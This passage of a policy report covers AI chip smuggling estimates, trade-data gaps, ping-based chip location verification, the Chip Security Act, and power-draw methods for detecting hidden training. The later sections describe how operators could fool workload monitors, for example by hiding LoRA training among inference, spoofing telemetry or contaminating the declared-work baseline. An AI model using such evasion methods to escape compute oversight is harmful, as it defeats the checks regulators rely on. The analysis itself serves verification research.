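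The 5% and 10% figures are compatible. Adding Epoch AI's middle estimate of smuggled chips to the chips Chinese companies bought legally or made at home gives nearly 1.9 million H100-equivalents, about 9% of the world total at the end of 2025. Estimates based on company accounts and customs records are therefore similar, though the same group produced both.

General trade statistics would give a much less accurate count. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) calculates that the United States must import around 15% of the world's chips on net, but the country reports chip imports of only $40 billion, about 3% of the world total. Many chips enter inside phones, computers and servers, which customs officials record under other headings, so tracing AI chips also requires tracking servers.

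Chips sold to Chinese companies may also still be outside mainland China. According to House committee records summarised in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026), the US Commerce Department gave Chinese companies permission to buy 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips in the six months to May 2026. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports, citing two people familiar with the matter, that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Each H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so moving that stockpile to the mainland would add almost a third to the 1.9 million H100-equivalents above. UN trade statistics count Hong Kong separately from China.

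### Estimating smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about 3% of the world's compute and roughly a third of China's. The estimate covers only chips physically in China.

Smugglers have to divert chips from the legal supply chain and then sell them in China. Epoch AI modelled these two steps separately and compared the results. Both models are Monte Carlo simulations, in which a computer draws a random value for each uncertain number, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to get a range of estimates.

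#### The diversion model

The first model starts with a list of alleged cases from indictments and news investigations in 2024 and 2025:

| Alleged case | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | about 80,000 | about 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | about 50,000 | about 111,000 |
| Aperia | about 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| Li Ming | about 5,600 | about 5,600 |
| Mike | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| William | 2,400 | 2,400 |
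| Leslie Zhou | about 2,000 | about 2,000 |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 |
| ALX Solutions | about 1,600 | about 1,600 |
| Three smaller cases | 466 | about 150 |
| Total, as Epoch AI gives it | about 157,000 | about 282,000 |

Supermicro and Megaspeed account for almost 90% of the computing power in the table, and both cases are uncertain. US prosecutors accuse several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers to a front company that passed most of them on to China. In the indictment, they specifically trace only $510 million of servers to China, from shipments in April and May 2025. Epoch AI assumes the true value was between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion.

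Journalists found that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The uncatalogued 50,000 or so did not necessarily go to China, and Epoch AI's range for the number that did starts at zero. Researchers at C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced Megaspeed's ownership and found that its ultimate owners may have ties to China.

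The model then adjusts the list for false or exaggerated allegations and for smuggling that nobody has detected. In simplified form:

smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

Suppose half of the 282,000 H100-equivalents reached China and investigators have detected a quarter of all smuggling. The smuggled total would be 141,000 ÷ 0.25, or 564,000. With a detection rate of 10% it would be 1.4 million, and with 80% it would be about 176,000. The full model gives a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

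Epoch AI's median estimate of the detection rate for smuggled chips is about 25%. The report gives the upper end of the 90% interval as 80% in the main text and 60% in a note. Nobody has measured this rate, so Epoch AI drew on research on tax evasion, where the detection rate is about 25%, and corporate fraud, where it is about 33%. It expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because investigators who catch a repeat offender can often uncover earlier shipments. The argument is plausible, but the whole result depends on it, and smugglers who have never been caught may differ from those who have.

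#### The resale model

The second model estimates the size of the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 stores that claimed to have the chips. One seller told the *Times* that companies ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

smuggled chips per year = sellers × chips per seller ÷ share of chips that pass through sellers

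For 2024, Epoch AI assumed that 38 to 150 sellers of smuggled chips each handled 204 to 12,000 chips. It also assumed that these sellers accounted for about 82% of the trade and that end users arranged the rest. With middle values of 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, the sellers handled 120,000 chips, and dividing by 0.82 gives a total of about 146,000. The model allows for larger sellers between April and July 2025, when the US blocked sales of the H20 and the *Financial Times* reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion of chips.

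This model's median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The upper end is high because the model multiplies the number of sellers by the volume per seller, and both are very uncertain.

Epoch AI reached 660,000 by averaging random draws from the two models, giving more weight to the diversion model. Averaging narrowed the interval without adding evidence. The models also share some evidence. Five of the cases in the diversion table appear in the resale data too, and some of the chips the *Financial Times* found on sale may be the ones in the Supermicro indictment. The separate intervals are therefore a more cautious guide than the combined one.

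#### Other estimates

Grunewald and Fist made the first detailed estimate for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) describes that work. Zakaria later extended it to 2025 in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. The table gives medians in H100-equivalents as Epoch AI compares them, with 90% intervals in brackets:

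| Period | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | uses the CNAS estimate | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
| Both years | – | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

Epoch AI's estimates are higher mainly because it assumes that the smuggled chips were newer and faster. The gap is smaller in number of chips, which Epoch AI puts at 466,000 and ChinaTalk at 378,000.

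The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took its resale method and several inputs from CNAS. The estimates are also sensitive to single events. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro indictment.

Direct evidence of individual shipments covers only a tiny part of these totals. In trade records, C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth $13.4 million, enough for about 500 chips at $25,000 each. C4ADS also found Chinese universities and research institutions buying at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It counted only chips the documents mentioned by name, so its numbers are a minimum. They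 confirm that smuggling happens but are little help in estimating its scale.

### What trade records reveal

Trade records can also expose smuggling when two countries report different values for the same trade. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap of $3.2 billion.

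A smuggler would create this kind of gap by hiding the goods' destination from Malaysian officials but declaring them truthfully in China, where customs doesn't enforce American export controls. Such gaps also arise innocently, because China records where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they send them. If a company assembles a server in Malaysia and ships it to China through Singapore, Malaysia records an export to Singapore and China records an import from Malaysia.

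The same difference explains an even larger gap for Taiwan. China's reported server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's reported server exports to China, according to Nanos and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis. When a server made in Taiwan reaches China through Malaysia, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia, while China records an import from Taiwan. The gap shows that goods travel through third countries, which is legal for ordinary servers.

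Prices help separate AI servers from ordinary ones. Nanos and colleagues divided the value of servers in the Malaysian and Indonesian trade by the number of units and got $350,000 to $450,000 each. Ordinary servers cost much less, so an average that high suggests many contained AI chips. At $400,000 a server and eight chips per server, the $3.2 billion gap would be 8,000 servers, or 64,000 chips. That is 64,000 H100-equivalents if the chips were H100s and about 160,000 if they were B200s. Both figures are well within Epoch AI's estimate of total smuggling, and Malaysia is only one route.

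For 2026, Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of this trade. At the same price, that would be about 220,000 chips, or up to 550,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the trade may be legal, since Washington began licensing H200 sales to China in 2026 and Beijing allowed some of those chips in. Nanos and colleagues think the largest source of smuggled chips is the United States, through re-exports.

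The trade data for the first half of the route is just as hard to interpret. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia rose 366% in a year to $1.87 billion in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. But the customs category includes laptops as well as AI servers, and Malaysia was building many data centers of its own.

#### Converting 1.5 gigawatts into chips

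Nanos and colleagues make the much larger claim that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. They do not say which years this covers, or whether the figure is the power of the chips alone or of the whole data centers around them. Data centers draw roughly twice the rated power of their chips, so the implied number of chips differs by a factor of about two depending on which they mean.

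An H100 is rated at 700 watts. A B200 is rated at about 1,000 watts and has about 2.3 times the H100's speed. Dividing 1.5 gigawatts by these figures gives:

| Assumed chips | If 1.5 GW is data center power | If 1.5 GW is chip power |
|---|---|---|
| All H100s | 1.1 million H100-equivalents | 2.1 million |
| All B200s | 1.7 million | 3.4 million |

OpenAI's data centers provide a real-world check. At the end of 2025, its fleet used 1.9 gigawatts for about 1.74 million H100-equivalents. At that ratio, 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.4 million.

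The claim falls mostly in the upper part of Epoch AI's range of 290,000 to 1.6 million if it refers to data center power, and outside the range if it refers to chip power. But Epoch AI's estimate stops at the end of 2025, and Nanos and colleagues were writing in December 2026. If smuggling continued through 2026 at the 2025 rate, Epoch AI's median would rise to about 1.1 million, which matches the lowest figure in the table. The data center reading is therefore plausible, while the chip reading would mean Epoch AI had missed most of the smuggling. SemiAnalysis keeps much of its data for paying customers, so outsiders cannot yet tell which reading is right.

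### Compute that China rents

The least certain part of China's compute is in other countries. ChinaTalk's count of everything Chinese companies can use comes to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million:

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | about 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | about 452,000 |
| Chips from Chinese designers | about 904,000 |
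| Compute rented or used abroad | about 1,026,000 |

Zakaria estimated the last row from known projects, such as the cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that ByteDance uses through Oracle. He then added an allowance for undiscovered projects. The interval is 600,000 to 1.8 million. He asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would say.

The second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total from demand instead. Corvino estimated that China's chatbots, business software, recommendation systems and other AI services need 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously. He assumed that chips in service are busy 55% of the time, which raises the requirement to 431,000, and added 128,000 for training, for a minimum of about 558,000. He then assumed that only 20% of the chips China has bought are working at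 any moment, because many are in transit, in reserve or waiting for installation. Dividing 558,000 by 0.2 gives 2.8 million, the same as Zakaria's total.

The match is less impressive than it looks, because the 20% is a judgement. Assuming 10% would give 5.6 million, and assuming 30% would give 1.9 million. The demand method does support the minimum, since China could hardly run its existing services on much less than half a million H100-equivalents.

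### How much precision each policy needs

These estimates are good enough for a government to tell whether it is ahead of a rival. Suppose Chinese companies had 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal purchases and domestic production at the end of 2025, plus the upper estimates for smuggling (1.6 million) and rental (1.8 million), for a total of 4.6 million out of 20 million. Even if all the rented chips were in the United States, American users would still have nearly three times as many. The size of the lead is less certain. At current growth rates, a three-to-one lead equals a little over a year of growth, while the seven-to-one lead in the customs data equals about two years. Parrack's argument that the United States could slow its own research and stay ahead is much weaker if the lead is the smaller one.

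Estimates of growth need even less precision, because a method that misses the same fraction of chips every year still gives the right growth rate. It would underestimate growth if that fraction rose, as might happen if smugglers got better at avoiding detection.

Outside estimates are too rough to enforce a quota such as the January 2026 rule's 50% cap on shipments to China. An estimate that could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 cannot show whether Nvidia's sales to China were 45% or 55% of its American sales, so BIS needs the company's own records.

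Enforcing a worldwide limit on training would require far more than these methods can provide. One percent of the stock at the end of 2025 was 200,000 H100-equivalents, too few for any of them to detect. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, that many chips could carry out a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 35 hours. The November rule's threshold for rented compute, about 758 H100s, is less than 0.004% of the stock. Even more accurate national totals would not show where particular chips are, so inspectors looking for a cluster of either size would need to get that information from sellers' and operators' records or from the chips themselves.

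## Can a chip prove where it is?

A chip can prove that it is close to a known place by answering a coded message quickly enough. This is one form of location verification, which means checking that a chip is where its owner says it is. Policymakers want these checks mainly to enforce export controls, because company accounts and customs records can't show whether a particular chip is still with its approved buyer. The checks are better at clearing honest owners than at catching smugglers, so they work best alongside visits by inspectors. By 9 December 2026, Congress was close to passing a bill that would require some form of location check for exported AI chips.

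### How a ping works

The leading proposal, ping-based location verification, uses "landmark" servers at known, trusted sites. Each chip holds a private key, a secret number with which it can sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but cannot forge one. Advanced chips can already prove their identity in this way, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*. A check has four steps:

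1. The landmark server sends the chip a new random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends back the result.
3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature against the public key on file for that chip.
4. The server converts the time into a maximum distance.

The number has to be new each time so that an old reply is useless. The last step works because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. The message has to go there and back, so

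maximum distance in km = 300 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose a server in Singapore receives a valid reply from a chip in 8 milliseconds. The chip must be within 300 × 8 ÷ 2 = 1,200 km. It could be in Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta, but not in Beijing, which is about 4,500 km away. A reply from there would take at least about 30 milliseconds.

| Location of the chip | Distance from Singapore | Fastest possible reply | Fastest reply through straight fibre |
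|---|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur | about 310 km | 2 ms | 3 ms |
| Jakarta | about 900 km | 6 ms | 9 ms |
| Hainan, the nearest Chinese province | about 2,000 km | 13 ms | 20 ms |
| Hong Kong | about 2,600 km | 17 ms | 26 ms |
| Beijing | about 4,500 km | 30 ms | 45 ms |

Light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, and cables rarely run straight, so real replies take longer than the times in the third column. A server that used fibre speed in its calculation would draw a smaller circle, of 800 km in this example. The larger circle is safer because it is valid whatever route the signal takes.

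GPS would be more precise than delay-based checks, but satellite signals often can't get through data center walls and can be faked, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. IAPS's 2024 paper *Location Verification for AI Chips* concludes that delay-based checks would be hard to fake and precise enough for export controls. They also give owners some privacy, because a ping does not reveal a chip's exact location or expose the data it is processing, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes.

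A fast reply proves that the chip is near, because no signal can travel faster than light, but a slow reply may also come from a nearby chip if the network is congested, the cable route is roundabout or the server is busy. If a chip in Kuala Lumpur takes 40 milliseconds to answer, the server can only tell that it is within 6,000 km, a range that includes Beijing. One fast reply is enough, so the server can send many pings and keep the fastest result. If every reply is slow, investigators need a landmark closer to the chip or a different kind of check.

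Small delays matter most near borders. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a landmark there would need a reply within 1 millisecond to show that a chip had not crossed the border, and ordinary network delays could use up that time. The Singapore server needs a reply within 13 milliseconds to rule out Hainan, and a normal connection from a data center in the city or in neighbouring Johor should easily be fast enough.

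### Pings and inspections

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares pings with other forms of geolocation, inventory management tools, and inspections in person, by video and by mail. CSET judges the methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and concludes that pings and physical inspections are the most feasible. Pings are more robust than the other remote methods. They are also more cost-effective than physical inspections and scale better as the number of chips grows.

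CSET recommends using pings for routine checks and physical inspections to follow up leads. For example, suppose smugglers have diverted 3% of a million exported chips, and all the diverted chips fail their ping checks. Suppose 5% of the other chips also fail for innocent reasons, such as a slow connection. The system would flag 30,000 diverted chips and 48,500 honestly held ones, so about 38% of the flagged chips would be diverted. That is far too low for a prosecution, but it is much higher than the 3% that inspectors would find by checking chips at random.

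Inspectors don't have to examine every chip at a site. If they choose chips at random from the owner's list and ask to see them,

chance of finding at least one missing = 1 − (1 − share missing)ⁿ

where n is the number of chips they check. When 5% of the chips are missing, a sample of 59 gives a 95% chance of finding a gap, whether the site has 5,000 chips or 50,000. When 1% are missing, the sample has to be 299. The arithmetic makes a single visit fairly cheap, but someone still has to travel to each site. A visit also shows only what was there that day, while a server can repeat a ping every hour.

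A third method is to hide tracking devices in shipments that US authorities already suspect. SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025) cites an August 2025 Reuters report that they had done this with servers at high risk of diversion. These trackers can help build a case against particular smugglers, but fitting and following one for every exported server would be a much larger task.

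#### Cost and control

CSET expects location verification to have a "feasible but non-trivial" cost. IAPS had estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, about the price of 33 to 40 H100s. The CSET plan also includes inspections and an outside operator, so the IAPS estimate is a poor guide to the cost of a full national programme.

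The system needs a record of where each chip is supposed to be, because a ping from Malaysia is of little use unless someone knows whether the chip belongs there. CSET wants one body to track each chip's intended location, even after several changes of owner, and to report when the chip is elsewhere. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties. If each owner had this duty instead, the one most likely to be hiding a diversion would be responsible for reporting it.

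CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark and reporting servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. A chip designer that ran them would be checking on its own customers and could lose sales if its checks were strict. CSET suggests starting by letting companies choose their own methods. After a testing period, BIS could mandate the best ones or continue to let companies choose.

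### What a location check misses

CSET supports location verification with reservations. It warns that the checks have significant, under-examined shortcomings that limit their effectiveness and net value. Some limits come from how the checks work.

A chip can respond to a location check only while it is switched on, connected to the network and running the right software. Chips in storage can't respond, and newly delivered ones can wait months for installation, so a lack of response is weak evidence of smuggling unless it lasts. A valid signature shows that the chip's key is nearby, which proves the chip is nearby only if the key has never left it. The system therefore depends on how well the chip's maker protects its keys, and also on how honestly the operator runs the landmarks.

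Another problem is that the system wouldn't cover every chip. The holders of chips already smuggled into China have no reason to enrol them, and chips that Huawei makes in China are outside the system too. A rule for exports would also leave out chips that stay in the United States, where most of the world's AI compute is. That doesn't matter much for slowing a rival, but a worldwide limit on AI would have to cover those chips.

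A failed check also comes only after the chip has gone. Investigators can still use it to identify which buyer to question, and BIS can then refuse that buyer further chips. This is why CSET describes the benefits as leads for investigators and higher costs for smugglers. A front company is less useful to smugglers if it can make only one large purchase before someone notices than if it can keep buying for two years.

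Finally, a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. The cluster that ByteDance rents in Johor would pass every location check if Johor were its approved location.

### The Chip Security Act

Republican Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 with Democratic Representative Bill Foster. Senator Tom Cotton sponsors the Senate version, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorses the bill. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill requires chips and servers under export classifications 3A090 and 4A090 to have a "chip security mechanism" before export.

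The term is broader than it sounds. A July 2025 text, the US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists four options:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- periodic certifications by a US-headquartered company that it can account for all its chips
- pings through a trusted landmark server
- other mechanisms, at the discretion of the Secretary of Commerce

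A company could therefore comply without any tracking technology. The second option suits American cloud companies with data centers abroad, provided the Secretary accepts that they keep continuous and secure control of their chips. The bill also does not require a way to disable chips remotely. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill, quotes a clause under which the bill cannot be read as requiring "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

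The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to American Compass. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compares its deadlines with the original ones. Rehman has no legal background, but quotes the March text at length:

| Requirement | May 2025 text | March 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Basic mechanism on exported chips | Within 180 days | Within one year |
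| Rule on reporting failed checks | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Requiring the stronger mechanisms | Commerce "shall" do so | Commerce "may" do so, within two years of the assessment |

In the slowest case, stronger mechanisms would become compulsory about four years after the act passed. The change from 180 days to a year could let many more chips ship without a mechanism. At a growth rate of 2.5 times a year, the world's stock of AI computing power increases by about 57% in 180 days and 150% in a year. If exports grow at the same pace, most of the capacity abroad a year after the act passes will have shipped without a mechanism, unless Commerce moves faster than the law requires. The March text also covers later reexports and transfers within a foreign country, so it would apply to some of those chips if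 they legally changed hands.

The mechanism's purpose also became less specific. In August 2025 a version before the US House of Representatives (2025) required one that "permits location verification". Under the March text, it must reliably verify whether a chip "has been illegally diverted", and only "to the maximum extent practicable". A regulator could accept evidence that a chip is not in China, the kind of evidence a ping provides, without learning where the chip is.

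The March text made the reporting duty stricter. CSIS describes the original duty as reporting credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The March text requires companies to tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time to check or repair it. Slow and missing replies count as failures to confirm, so a company could not treat months of silence as a sign that a chip had not been diverted. BIS would probably receive many reports about chips that had not been diverted, and would need enough staff to sort them.

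Rehman finds two more weaknesses in the text. It calls for "periodic" audits, which could be announced in advance, giving an owner time to prepare. Rehman wants random or very short-notice visits in addition to scheduled ones, as in nuclear inspections. The text also allows, but does not require, Commerce to keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Without that record, the single responsible body that CSET recommends would have little to check its pings against.

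#### The December 2026 defence bill

Supporters attached the act to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In June the US House of Representatives (2026) published an amendment by Huizenga that would have Commerce start assessing mechanisms on the day the act became law and look for ways to detect illegal access to chips as well as diversion. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that in early December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to add the act and two other chip bills to the final package.

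The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that it includes the Chip Security Act. The House Rules Committee was due to take up the bill on 9 December, before final votes in both chambers. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the package also contains a softened MATCH Act. A former White House official told Shepardson and Freifeld that the package would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make Commerce require licences for remote access.

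The act was not yet law on 9 December, and the president would still have to sign the defence bill after both chambers passed it. If it takes effect that month with the committee's deadlines, the basic requirement will start by December 2027.

### Is the mandate feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, came out against the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". It has also argued that rushing "complex, costly, and unproven" features into law could undermine trust in American chips, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Some companies support the bill, including GeoComply, which signed a letter backing it and said better location verification would be good for both security and industry, though it sells location-checking services.

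Foster says Nvidia took a different view in private. He told *MIT Technology Review* in November 2026 that when he discussed the technical measures with Nvidia's representatives, they replied, "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster's account is weak evidence by itself, because he is a sponsor of the bill and is recalling unrecorded conversations. He does know the subject, having worked as a particle physicist and designed computer chips. In 2025 he told Reuters that much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's products, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed.

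Nvidia's own actions are better evidence. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a small program on the customer's servers collects data on the chips' health, integrity and inventory, which Nvidia combines with communication delays to estimate where the chips are. The tool was optional at first. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made it compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) based outside the United States. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, that BIS audits use its records, and that Nvidia will keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

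The industry association's description of the technology as "untested" is therefore out of date. Heritage also reports that developers have demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s. But Fleet Intelligence covers less than 2% of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips that Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025. Its users also chose to install it, so they had no reason to resist it. Their experience shows that the software runs, but gives little evidence of how well it would work against an owner determined to deceive it. Nvidia runs the tool itself, which is the conflict of interest that CSET wants to avoid.

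Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, because chips sit inside servers in opaque, many-layered facilities. This is a stronger argument against tracking every chip continuously than against the act. Export enforcement only requires checking each chip's location occasionally, and the act accepts audits where pings don't work. A mandate that allows audits can hardly be technically infeasible, though it may be expensive. It is still unclear whether a determined smuggler could defeat the pings, and CSET's proposed testing period would help to find out.

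Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, verified before the chip could connect. An unlicensed chip would not work. This would give the government much more power than the Chip Security Act does, and would make the security of the licensing system as important as the security of the chips.

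## Can outsiders tell what a data center is computing?

Outsiders can partly tell what a data center is computing. In laboratory tests in 2026, researchers could usually tell from a chip's power draw within seconds whether it was training a model. The tests covered one to eight chips at a time, far fewer than a frontier data center holds. They did not include reinforcement learning, a form of training that consists largely of inference.

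A chip's location does not reveal what it is computing, because the same chips can train a new model one day and answer customers' questions the next. Some rules depend on what chips are used for, and checking this is called workload verification. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would restrict large training runs but allow inference. The November 2026 export rule exempts chips that run recommender systems, but not the same chips when they train language models.

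Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task into four checks:

- the operator really did the work it declared
- the declared work complies with the rules
- known data centers are doing no large undeclared work
- nobody has a large hidden data center

A cheat would target the weakest check, so the system is only about as strong as that one. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle perform all four checks by itself. They consider only work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months.

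| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip security features | Chips keep signed records of what they run | Hackers can probably defeat the features in current chips |
| Network taps | Devices copy data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power draw and similar signals, and trusted computers rerun samples of the declared work | The measurements are imprecise |
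| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | States spy on each other's AI projects | Other countries cannot easily confirm the findings |

The three layers that rely on people could start soonest. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues examined how states could verify several possible agreements. According to an IAPS summary, they deliberately made pessimistic assumptions about the technology and the politics to make their conclusions more robust.

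### Reports and customer checks

The least intrusive method is to ask developers what they are doing. From October 2023 to January 2025, a US executive order required them to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). A developer can lie in a report, but usually needs accomplices. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini, any of whom could become a whistleblower. A secret project would involve fewer people, and the number could fall further as AI systems take over engineering work.

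Cloud companies can be a second source of information, because developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute. In a "know your customer" check, the provider finds out who a customer is and who owns it. US export rules already require some of this from Chinese buyers of H200s and from data center operators covered by the November 2026 rule.

These checks identify the customer but not what the customer is computing. A customer could also split a training run among several providers so that each sees only a small job. Rahman and Tajdari point out that catching this depends on whether each provider can recognise training on its own machines. Identity checks don't help when a company such as Google trains models on its own chips.

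### Signs of training in power draw

During training, a chip runs data forward through the model, works backward to calculate how each weight should change, and then updates the weights. Inference involves only the forward step. The backward step takes about twice as much computation as the forward one, so training uses roughly three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text. An operator can spread that energy use over time but cannot avoid it.

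Rahman and Tajdari collected nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip and built a classifier that distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Over five rounds, they tried to fool it with 20 families of disguise and then retrained it on the disguises that worked. It detected at least 99.6% of disguised training on servers with several chips, even when it had not seen that disguise before. Its worst result was about 43%, against an attacker who knew how the classifier worked and hid LoRA training among inference. LoRA uses less computing power than full training because it adjusts a small add-on instead of all the model's weights.

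The classifier also wrongly flagged about 3% of the half-minute samples that contained no training. If those errors came at an even rate, a chip that spent all day serving customers would produce about 88 false flags, so a regulator would have to look for repeated flags. A more serious weakness is that the operator controls the software that reads the figures. Without extra security in the chip, the operator could replace them with figures recorded when the chip was not training.

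Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that weakness by clamping a probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200. They made five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of activity, and their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power as the chip updated the weights. LoRA hidden among inference was again the hardest case. The classifier caught 48% to 88% of it, or at least 98% after they added a rule to detect the dip. The disguises they tried slowed training by 28% to 69%.

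Both classifiers learn from examples of training, and they do worse against disguises absent from those examples. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a method that needs no such examples. Inspectors record the power signature of the operator's declared work, and a monitor flags anything different. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained hidden training. When it ran continuously, it caught all 188 episodes in which an operator switched between inference and training, with a median delay of 3 seconds.

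An alarm from this monitor means only that the chip did something undeclared, which could be harmless work such as a climate simulation. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, far too many for inspectors to follow up. An operator could also sabotage the method by secretly training a model while inspectors recorded the declared work. Adding 18 samples of training to 340 samples of declared work made the monitor miss one kind of hidden training completely, and nothing indicated that it had failed. Kimpson ran these tests on one chip, with a model of only 168 million weights.

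Power readings are much less useful for measuring how much computing a site did. The energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the values and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measurements of Nvidia A100s. In the worst case, power readings alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. Under the strictest extra conditions, which included the ability to rerun the declared work, the limit fell to 5.9%. If that share held at a site with 100,000 H100s, the operator could still hide 10²⁵ FLOP in about 20 days.

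### Recording what leaves the building

An operator that trains a model in secret still has to get it, or its answers, out of the data center. Harack and colleagues proposed "digital perimeters" that would record a cluster's traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach into a design for a gateway on every link between a data center and the outside world.

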